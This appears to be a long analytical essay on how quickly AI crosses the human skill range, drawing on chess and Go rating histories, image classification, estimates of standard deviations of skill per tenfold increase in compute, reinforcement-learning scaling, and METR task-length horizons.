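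If AI is much better at some tasks than others, each task has its own range, and the ranges begin at different levels of compute. Davidson saw signs that language models would solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less training compute than others. Suppose two tasks each have a range with a width of 100, and the second range begins four orders of magnitude above the first. At fivefold annual growth, AI crosses each range in 2.9 years but takes 8.6 years to get from the bottom of the first to the top of the second. For almost three of those years, AI is better than the best human at the first task and worse than the weak amateur at the second.

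When there are many tasks, differences in how much computing power they require can matter more than the width of the human range on any one task. From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* quotes Robin Hanson's suggestion that these requirements are lognormally distributed, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Exponential growth in compute then moves AI along the bell curve at a constant speed. If the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude and compute grows fivefold a year, AI goes from doing 16 percent of tasks to 84 percent in 5.7 years. Reaching 98 percent takes almost three years more, and the share never quite reaches 100 percent. A single crossing time makes most sense for one well-defined task with one agreed measure of skill, such as a board game.

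## How long did the crossing take in chess, Go and image recognition?

Chess has the longest usable record, because its players share one rating scale and chess programs go back to 1957. Thompson and colleagues assembled most of this record. They found that exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in five fields. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM mainframe to Komodo 13.1, which played in the 2019 world computer championship. The ratings come from games against people up to 2006 and from games between programs after that, because programs had become too strong for people to test. Computing power here means the number of positions a program examines per second.

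For Go, which has far more possible moves than chess, the researchers used results against human players and measured computing power in arithmetic operations per second. The Go series starts in 1990 because little data survives on the hardware that earlier programs used. For each game, they fitted a straight line to ratings against the logarithm of computing power.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
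| Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Standard error of that figure | 16 | 24 |
| Data points | 31 | 104 |
| Share of variation in ratings that computing power accounts for | 88% | 49% |
| Growth in computing power per year | 38% | 95% |
| Growth in rating per year | 37.6 points | 84 points |

A lead of 242 points means an expected score of 80 percent. The two slopes are probably this close by coincidence, because the researchers had to convert Go ranks and handicaps into Elo points. The Go line also fits much worse. A typical Go program's rating is almost 400 points off the line, which is more than the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power. One likely reason is Monte Carlo tree search, a method of judging positions by sampling many possible continuations. From 2006, it made Go programs much stronger without any change in hardware.

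The evidence from the other three fields varies in quality. The weather data are good, with computing power accounting for 94 percent of the variation in three-day forecasts. The protein-folding line is based on five systems. The oil line is based on a single company, BP. The researchers dropped ExxonMobil and Total because they had too few data points, and Chevron because its success rates jumped between 0 and 100 percent.

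### Was it the computing power?

Ratings and computing power both rose for sixty years, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The 242-point figure also includes gains from any better algorithms that arrived alongside faster machines. Thompson and colleagues concede in their conclusion that computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to exploit it.

They argue that more computing causes better results, mainly by citing experiments that engineers in these fields run anyway. American weather forecasters, for example, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. They also point out that the owners of these systems spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, which would have been foolish if it didn't help.

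Their statistical check is less reassuring. It compares changes in rating and computing power from one data point to the next, which removes their shared upward trend. The effect in Go falls only a little, to 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power. In chess it falls from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power account for just 3 percent of the changes in rating. The researchers fairly point out that the test is harsh, since programmers need time to make use of new hardware, but the drop in chess is still large.

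The cleanest evidence comes from giving the same program more computing power. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open reimplementation of a DeepMind game program, reports that doubling the search per move added about 200 Elo points even for the final, very strong version. That is about 660 points for a tenfold increase, nearly three times the historical figure for Go. The team behind IBM's chess machine Deep Blue had expected about 200 points per tenfold increase in speed. More computing power therefore does make a program stronger, but the size of the gain depends on the program.

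The reverse experiment runs new software on old hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite one in which a modern chess algorithm on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue defeated in 1997 with far more computing power. The 242-point figure is therefore best read as the rate observed over a period when hardware and software improved together.

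### The chess prediction and the chess record

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes 800 as a beginner's rating and 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, as the highest ever recorded for a human. At 242 points per order of magnitude of computing power, crossing that 2,082-point range requires an increase of 8.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 400 million. Computing power in chess grew 38 percent a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, so the crossing would take about 61 years at that rate.

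The crossing in chess took about 49 years. AI Impacts counts from Bernstein's program in 1957 to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list.

About half of the twelve-year gap comes from improvement that computing power doesn't account for. Growth in computing power of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year should have added 34 points a year, but ratings rose by 37.6. At that pace, covering the range takes 55 years.

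Error in the endpoints could account for the remaining six years. Programs scatter around the fitted line by about 180 points, or five years of progress, so a weak program at the start and a strong one at the end would be enough to produce the difference. The starting rating is especially doubtful. The figure of 800 in 1957 comes from a chart in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. On Thompson and colleagues' line, a program that examines one position a second has a rating of 1,078, and a rating of 800 corresponds to one position every 14 seconds. At 37.6 points a year, a crossing that starts at 1,078 instead takes 48 years.

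The end date is also debatable. Using Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would shorten the crossing to 40 years. AI Impacts chose the later date because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. Deep Blue was also an exceptional machine, built when spending on chess hardware was at its peak.

The 61-year figure isn't a successful forecast, even a rough one, because the slope and growth rate used to calculate it come from the same history as the 49 years and were bound to give a similar result.

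The choice of lower end matters far more than these corrections. AI Impacts uses 2200 for professional level. The gap from there to 2882 is 682 points, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, which takes about 20 years at the historical growth rate. If ratings rose in a straight line between AI Impacts' two endpoints, programs reached the level of a weak professional (2200) in about 1990, two thirds of the way through the crossing, and took another 16 years to pass the best human.

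### Other games, and photographs

AI Impacts and others have dated several more crossings.

| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 20 |
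| Limit poker | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| Image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The figure for draughts is from AI Impacts (2020). *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki, because early programs seldom played in tournaments and so had no ratings. By those guesses, Go programs were better than beginners by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing could have taken well over thirty years.

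StarCraft is a real-time strategy game. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that AI entered the human range when the game was released, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional known as MaNa by five games to none. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right. In 2019 AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. As many as 135 players could have been at that level, so AI had not quite reached the top of the human range after twenty years.

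*AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives the poker dates, which are for limit hold 'em, a form of the game with fixed bet sizes. The 18 years are measured from the level of a better-than-average player, so a crossing from beginner level would have taken longer.

Image classification is the exception. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in its best-known test a person or program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) puts the lower end of the human range at a 19 percent error rate, the median of five people who tried the test. The upper end is 5.1 percent, the error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on the categories. AlexNet, an early deep neural network, got 15.3 percent wrong in 2012. A network built by Kaiming He and colleagues passed the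 upper end in 2015, with 4.5 percent wrong.

The three-year figure for image recognition is uncertain at both ends. Nobody labels photographs competitively, so there is no champion to compare programs with, and a very gifted specialist might have stayed ahead of them for longer. The lower end is the median of only a handful of volunteers. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead measures from twice the trained annotator's error rate to half of it, and gets four years, from 2013 to 2017. Either way, the crossing was several times faster than in any of the games, although programs had needed more than 14 years to reach the level of untrained people.

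### Thirty years of Go, and thirty-six hours

Go programs took 19 months to get from first beating a professional without a handicap to beating the world's top-ranked player. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017.

Hardware explains little of it. In an internal tournament that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the version that beat Fan Hui had a rating of 3,144. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, had 4,858. At 246 points per tenfold increase, that gain of 1,714 points should have needed seven more orders of magnitude of computing power. But the Fan Hui version ran on 176 graphics processors, and Master ran on a single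 machine with four of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. DeepMind (2017) attributes the greater efficiency to better hardware and then to better algorithms. In one test, two changes to the design of the neural network were worth about 600 points each. (All this concerns the hardware on which the programs played. Training them took much more.)

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, is the most extreme case. It learned by playing itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and in each self-play game a search through possible continuations found better moves than the network suggested. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's moves and each game's winner, which made the next round of search stronger.

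Silver and colleagues' results support the common account that AlphaGo Zero went from nothing to superhuman in a few days or even hours. After three hours it grabbed stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of life and death and of controlling territory. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, so it had gone from beginner to beyond champion level in 33 hours. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. DeepMind soon extended the method to other games, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports superhuman play within 24 hours, starting from random play.

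If the chips ran at a constant rate, AlphaGo Zero had used 12 times as much compute after 36 hours as after three. That suggests a compute width of just over one order of magnitude. By comparison, 30 years of compute growth at 95 percent a year, the historical rate in Go, comes to almost nine orders of magnitude.

The figure of 12 is too low to be the width of the human range, because DeepMind used a network big enough for superhuman play from the start of training. A much smaller network, trained with a fraction of the compute, could have reached beginner level. Nine orders of magnitude is too high, because it includes decades in which people were still looking for the right method, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with it.

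The hours also understate the effort. The independent blog analysis *AlphaGo Zero* multiplies about five million games by 250 moves and 0.4 seconds of thinking per move. That is roughly 6,000 days of computing done in three days, so about 2,000 TPUs must have been working in parallel, a number one of the developers confirmed. A single TPU would have needed about seven and a half years to do what AlphaGo Zero did between its third hour and its thirty-sixth.

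With a good enough method and enough chips, a machine reached the top of the human range in a day and a half of training. This rules out one reason for expecting a slow crossing, that such skill inherently takes a machine years to acquire. But the length of a training run is not the length of a takeoff, and it can't replace Grace's thirty years.

### What a sceptic can take from this record

This evidence gives a sceptic about fast takeoff several arguments. The crossing took at least 18 years in all five games in the table, and the only short crossing has the least clearly defined endpoints. The AlphaGo Zero run also came after half a century of work on Go.

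In the most careful argument from this material, Thorstad reasons that because exponential growth in computing has brought linear gains at best, exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow faster than exponentially. He anticipates the objection that Elo ratings are a poor measure of intelligence and invites anyone who thinks so to supply another measure that shows exponential gains. He writes that nobody has yet supplied a plausible one.

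Chess supports him, because programs kept improving at almost the same pace after they overtook the best human. The best rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, or 47 points a year. Between 1957 and 2006, by AI Impacts' dates, programs had gained about 43 points a year.

The odds of winning, however, are a measure of the kind that Thorstad asks for. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply those odds by ten and a gain of 242 points multiplies them by four. At 37.6 points a year, a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent grew by 24 percent a year, which is exponential growth. Thorstad could reasonably answer that odds of winning are no more a measure of intelligence than Elo points are, but then the straight line in Elo is also weak evidence about how intelligence grew.

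More importantly, these crossings took decades partly because computing power grew slowly. The same widths would take much more or less time to cross at other growth rates.

| Range in chess | Compute width | At 38% a year (chess) | At 95% a year (Go) | At fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (800) to best human | 400 million | 61 years | 30 years | 12 years |
| Average player (1500) to best human | 510,000 | 41 years | 20 years | 8 years |
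| Professional (2200) to best human | 660 | 20 years | 10 years | 4 years |

Every column uses the linear Elo growth that Thorstad relies on, but the crossing from professional to best human can still take four years.

The last column is uncertain for two reasons. Fivefold is the growth rate of training compute, but the chess widths measure how fast a program searches while it plays, and the two may not have the same returns. The table also assumes that software would have kept up. If chess programmers needed calendar time to find better algorithms, hardware that improved five times as fast would not have shortened the crossing in proportion. The size of this effect depends on how much of the 242 points came from hardware, and the statistical check suggests that in chess it may have been less than half.

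### Is the human range narrow or wide?

Yudkowsky argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale of intelligence. If so, AI should pass from one level to the other quickly. In his 2017 essay *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander pointed out that game programs took decades to get from mediocre player to champion, which is odd if all humans fall within a tiny part of the scale.

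The figures support Alexander more than Yudkowsky. A factor of 400 million is a wide range, and Yudkowsky's diagram is hard to reconcile with the 49 years the crossing took in chess. AlphaGo Zero and image classification offer Yudkowsky some support, but it is weaker. AlphaGo Zero went from beginner to champion on a twelvefold increase in compute, but that figure is too low for the reason already given, and the range for image classification may leave out the best people.

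However, Yudkowsky's scale is about differences between brains, while much of the distance from 800 to 2882 in chess comes from study and practice. A rating of 800 describes someone who has recently learned the rules, and Einstein would presumably have played at about that level in his first week. A wide range in chess ratings is therefore compatible with small differences between the brains at either end.

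The range from 2200 upwards is a fairer test, because everyone in it has studied the game seriously. It still spans 2.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 630. That is too wide to count as a dot on the scale, but it is a small fraction of the factor of 400 million for the range that starts at a beginner.

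## How much computing separates ordinary from expert performance in language models?

Language models have no single scale, like Elo in chess, that runs from the novice lawyer or programmer to the best in the world. Developers usually track training by a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and by that measure the returns to compute look small. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, it grows as about the 1/20th power of training compute, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. Ten times the compute therefore makes a model 12 percent more accurate, and doubling its accuracy takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰).

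As with the weather forecasts, though, whether a 12 percent gain is large depends on how much human performance varies, so a few people have tried to measure the returns to compute in units of that variation.

### Standard deviations per tenfold increase

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises a language model's skill by about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) of the ability found among people in one profession. He based the figure on several kinds of conflicting evidence, and he describes the post that presents it as more speculative than his usual work.

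Greenblatt began with exams that both people and models have taken, where a percentile converts directly into standard deviations (SDs). From OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the gain was 0.5 SD on the SAT (the American college entrance test), 1.2 on the law school entrance test, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the graduate school entrance test, and 1.9 on a calculus exam. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. He concludes that a tenfold increase brings roughly 1 SD, but estimates from individual exams range from 0.3 (the SAT, if the factor was 30) to 1.9 (calculus, if it was 10).

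His next comparison uses o1-preview, o1 and o3, successive OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer. Each was about 1 SD better than the one before at Codeforces programming contests and at the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about the same.

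Those tenfold increases, however, were in compute for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Suppose reinforcement learning used 1 percent as much compute as pre-training for o1-preview, 10 percent for o1 and 100 percent for o3. Total training compute would then have only about doubled while skill rose by 2 SD. Greenblatt argues that reinforcement learning compute is still the right measure, because most of the improvement on contest problems comes from that stage.

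Brain size suggests much higher returns. A person whose brain is 1 SD larger than average, or about 12 percent, has an IQ about 0.3 SD higher. Making a brain ten times bigger takes about 20 such increases, which gives 6 SD. But developers with ten times as much training compute usually spend part of it on more data and make the model only about three times bigger, which halves the estimate to 3 SD. Greenblatt gives this less weight than the record of actual models, partly because brain size may correlate with other things that raise IQ.

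tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, built a similar toy model from neuron counts. (OOM stands for order of magnitude.) The number of neurons in the cortex has an SD of up to 17 percent, and brain volume explains perhaps 5 percent of the variation in test scores. If neurons had to explain all of it, their SD would need to be about 4.5 times larger, or 76 percent. The cleverest of ten billion people should be about 6.5 SD above the average, which puts that person at 5.9 times the average neuron count. A language model with six times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, needs about 36 times the training compute. On this estimate, only 1.5 orders of magnitude separate an ordinary person from a historic genius.

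The result depends heavily on adding the standard deviations together. If each standard deviation multiplies the neuron count instead, the genius needs 29 successive increases of 17 percent, which means 96 times as many neurons and about 9,000 times the compute. A commenter, niplav, identified this choice as the crux. tickybob defended addition by arguing that intelligence test scores follow a bell curve, but another commenter pointed out that test publishers rescale the scores to produce that curve.

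| Evidence | SD per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | About 1 (0.3 to 1.9 on single exams) |
| Contests, o1-preview to o3 | About 1, counting only reinforcement learning |
| AlphaGo Zero's training run | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |
| Neuron counts, adding SDs | About 4 |
| Neuron counts, multiplying | About 1.6 |

The AlphaGo Zero figure has the weakness already noted for that run, because it compares different points in the training of one oversized network. Greenblatt estimated the figure by eye from a chart, and he says the returns might be nearer 1 SD if the program could not search while playing. The two rows based on language models both give about 1, and he raises his estimate slightly because of the other evidence.

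He also meant the 1.2 to describe gains from better algorithms at a time when AI can already do all the work of AI research. He has since said that his estimates for progress at the current level of ability would probably be substantially lower, though he had not given it much thought. Using the figure to estimate the time from ordinary to expert performance therefore applies it outside the situation he meant, and probably makes that time look too short.

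### Copies, speed and rank

In Redwood Research's model, the same tenfold increase also allows three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast, so the AI workforce is more skilled and does 3.75 times as much work. Greenblatt combines skill, number of copies and speed because many algorithmic advances make a model cheaper to run or faster without making it cleverer. Developers who cared only about skill could gain little extra skill from those advances, and he thinks they would get 1.3 or 1.4 SD instead of 1.2.

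Greenblatt also measures skill by rank. Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement, and he guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves rank by a factor of 20. The two models can be compared in a profession of two million people, starting from the median worker.

| Tenfold increases in effective compute | Rank if each adds 1.2 SD | Rank if each improves rank 20-fold |
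|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 230,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 320 | 125 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |

The first steps in the right-hand column are doubtful because Greenblatt proposes the constant factor only for AI that is already in about the top quarter of the profession. The models differ more clearly near the top. Each further SD improves an AI's rank by a larger factor than the last, because the bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end. An AI ranked 2,700th (3 SD above the median) would reach about 27th place after one more tenfold increase in computing under the SD model, but only 135th under the rank model.

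Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall, but he thinks the rank model may be more accurate around the level of the best humans, because AI has historically taken longer to pass through that range than the SD model would predict. Chess programs, for example, took about 16 years to go from weak professional to world champion.

### From the median to the best

The best person in a profession of two million is just under 5 SD above the median. At 1.2 SD per tenfold increase in compute, AI needs 5/1.2 = 4.2 orders of magnitude more compute to go from the median to that level, a factor of about 15,000. The rank model gives 4.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 40,000. Both are smaller than the factor of 510,000 that separated an average player from the best human in chess.

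| Returns | Orders of magnitude, median to best | Compute doubles every two years | Fivefold a year | 1.2 orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 SD per tenfold | 8.3 | 55 years | 12 years | 6.9 years |
| 1 SD | 5 | 33 years | 7.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.2 SD | 4.2 | 28 years | 6.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 20-fold in rank | 4.6 | 31 years | 6.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 2 SD | 2.5 | 17 years | 3.6 years | 2.1 years |
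| 4 SD | 1.25 | 8 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |

With the same estimate of returns, the crossing takes 28 years in the third column and 3.5 years in the last. The third column assumes that hardware improves steadily but nobody spends more money or finds a better algorithm, so its 28 years supports a slow crossing only under that assumption. The last column uses Greenblatt's figure for the growth of effective compute, which includes spending and software. Even if that figure is twice too high, the crossing takes about seven years at current rates.

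Much of the commercially important variation in ability falls within a smaller range. Greenblatt suggests that the median employee of a leading AI company might be 1.5 SD above the median of the wider field, and its few best researchers 4.5 SD above. That 3 SD gap corresponds to 2.5 orders of magnitude of computing. AI would cross it in about two years at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, or in 17 years if compute doubled every two years.

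### IQ points per tenfold increase

An informal argument from 2026 estimates the returns to compute in IQ points by comparing two curves. When researchers plot a model's benchmark score against the logarithm of effective compute, the score tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It usually rises from 10 to 90 percent over 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude of compute, with an average of about one. Psychologists find a similar curve when they plot people's chances of answering a particular question correctly against their IQ. That rise from 10 to 90 percent typically takes 25 to 70 IQ points, or around 50. If the two curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

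The range in the argument is 25 to 100 IQ points per order of magnitude of compute. At 50 points, Moore's law alone, with a doubling every two years, would add about 7 points a year. Across the full range, it would add between 4 and 15. AI would need about 1.8 orders of magnitude to go from 3 SD below average to 3 SD above, a span of 90 IQ points. That takes 12 years if compute doubles every two years and a year and a half at Greenblatt's rate.

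One commenter objected that the shape of the benchmark curves comes from how benchmarks are designed. Nobody releases a test that models already pass, and designers mix easy and hard questions so that their tests last, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The reply was that the S is symmetrical only if compute is on a logarithmic axis, which makes the logarithm the natural scale. That is a reasonable argument for the logarithm but not for the figure of 50, because the exchange rate depends on how wide the curves are, and designers can widen a benchmark's curve by adding harder questions. The comparison is also between whole benchmarks and single IQ questions. A better experiment would give the same unpublished questions to people and to a range of models, but apparently nobody has done this properly.

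Another commenter compared large models with their smaller siblings. The small version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, has 320 billion parameters and the full version has 753 billion. By the usual rules for training, the full version should have needed over five times the compute, which would correspond to a gap of about 37 IQ points. The two did not seem nearly that far apart to the commenter. Distillation may explain this, since it gives small models some of their ability with little compute.

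AI's skills are also much more uneven than people's. A model may find some questions on an IQ test trivial and fail others that most people get right, so its total score rises more slowly than its ability on any one kind of question. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives models an IQ test with questions that are supposed to be absent from their training data. The best score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that is 15 to 20 points (1.0 to 1.3 SD) per tenfold increase, which is below the argument's range but close to Greenblatt's estimate. In the argument, this figure is a lower bound, because uneven skills hold down the total score. But an employer needs a worker who can do the whole job, including the parts it does badly, so the lower figure is probably more useful for predicting takeoff.

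The agreement is less impressive than it looks because an SD of IQ in the whole population differs from an SD of skill among lawyers or programmers. Greenblatt's exam scores have the same problem, and he admits that mixing the two kinds of SD is messy.

Some critics reject the idea of a common scale for intelligence. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published by Notes from the Circus, disputes Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Intelligence can be "linearly increasing" only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of something, and the essay argues that nobody has shown this. The objection is sound against statements about an IQ of 1,000, where no human scores exist to fix the scale. It has less force inside the human range, because whether a model outperforms 94 percent of the experts who took the same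 test doesn't depend on what intelligence is.

### Reinforcement learning buys less

All these estimates treat a tenfold increase in compute as equally useful however the compute is used. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, argued in October 2025 that compute used for reinforcement learning improves performance much less than compute used in other ways.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's AIME score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute the model spent thinking about each problem. Both cover about a hundredfold increase in compute. More thinking raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. That is half the slope, so going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning would take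 a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart for o3 fits this pattern, since the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning and thinking time with pre-training. Earlier estimates suggested that a hundredfold increase in pre-training improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking time. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking time for the same improvement, it must increase a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training.

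These models still improved quickly because reinforcement learning started with almost no compute. When it uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9 percent. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase from there would use five years of the world's electricity.

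On Ord's figures, scaling up reinforcement learning compute by three orders of magnitude improves performance as much as scaling up pre-training compute by one. If Greenblatt's 4.2 orders of magnitude from median to best were all pre-training, reinforcement learning alone would need 12.5. With compute growing fivefold a year, going from median to best would then take 18 years instead of six. No developer would rely on reinforcement learning alone, but the calculation shows that the amount of compute separating median from best depends on how developers use it as well as on the task.

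Ord's conversion is rough because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and he had no comparable training curves from other companies. It is also hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's finding that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning and a tenfold increase in effective compute for GPT-4 each improved performance by about 1 SD. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics contests. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord adds that the method is limited to abilities of this kind, and he predicts "appreciable slowing" from 2027. A critic replied that models need not always rely on long, compute-heavy reasoning, since developers can train the next model on what the present one works out.

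### Recent crossings

On some tests that human experts have also taken, models have crossed much of the expert range since 2023. On a set of difficult virology questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, did better than 43 percent of the experts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 61 percent in February 2024, and OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent in April 2025, although it still got fewer than half the questions right. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to o3, performance rose 1.27 standard deviations in 14 months, or 1.1 a year.

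Dividing that gain by the growth of computing gives an estimate of the return to compute, but the estimate depends on which growth rate is used.

| Quantity assumed to explain the whole gain | Growth in orders of magnitude a year | Implied SD per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of chips | 0.17 | 6.3 |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| Effective compute, Redwood Research's rate | 1.2 | 0.9 |
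| Effective compute, Epoch AI's best guess | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The first row is plainly wrong as an estimate of hardware's effect, because it attributes to cheaper chips all the gains from larger budgets, better algorithms and better training data over the same months. The bottom two rows include more of the inputs and give values a little below Greenblatt's 1.2, as he would expect for models at this level. These estimates are still rough, because the models came from different companies and nobody outside those companies knows how much compute went into each.

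One step in the virology record shows that performance can rise quickly with little improvement in hardware. In October 2024 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat 75 percent of the experts. Six weeks later o1 beat 89 percent. That is a gain of 0.56 SD, over two fifths of the gain in the whole 14 months, while chips improved by about 5 percent. The main change was that o1 had learned to reason at length before answering. Ord found that this first generation of reasoning models could make good use of about 30 times as much text per answer, so part of the improvement came from using more computing for each answer.

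The dates of a crossing are still good evidence of how fast AI moves through part of the human range when developers simultaneously spend more, improve their methods and let models think for longer. A forecaster who expects those efforts to continue can use the time between those dates directly, but one who expects budgets to level off needs to know how much each input contributed, which test scores alone don't show.

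## Can a steady gain in computing produce a rapid gain in what AI can do?

An exam percentile or a chess rating measures how well AI performs a task of fixed size. A lot of valuable work comes in larger pieces, where one mistake can spoil everything. If AI gets each step of a job right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the job, AI finishes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance of finishing falls to one half when

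n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

When mistakes are rare, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate.

| Success on each step | Steps at which the chance of finishing is one half | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

When an AI's success rate on a single step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, the length of job it finishes half the time rises tenfold. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by less than one percentage point and would be easy to miss.

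Suppose an AI's error rate per step halves whenever compute quadruples. Each halving doubles the length of job the AI can complete, so if compute grows fivefold a year, that length doubles about every ten months. Job length follows a power law in compute, so it doesn't jump, but it still grows from 100 steps to 4,000 in about four and a half years.

This calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that mistakes are independent, and that AI never repairs a mistake. None of these assumptions holds in real work. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right, but catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, can keep going as long as one that gets 99.9 percent right and repairs nothing. But an early misunderstanding can spoil every later step.

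### Task length in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. For the accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

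Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists several of METR's estimates.

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years, doubling every four to five months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles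 roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

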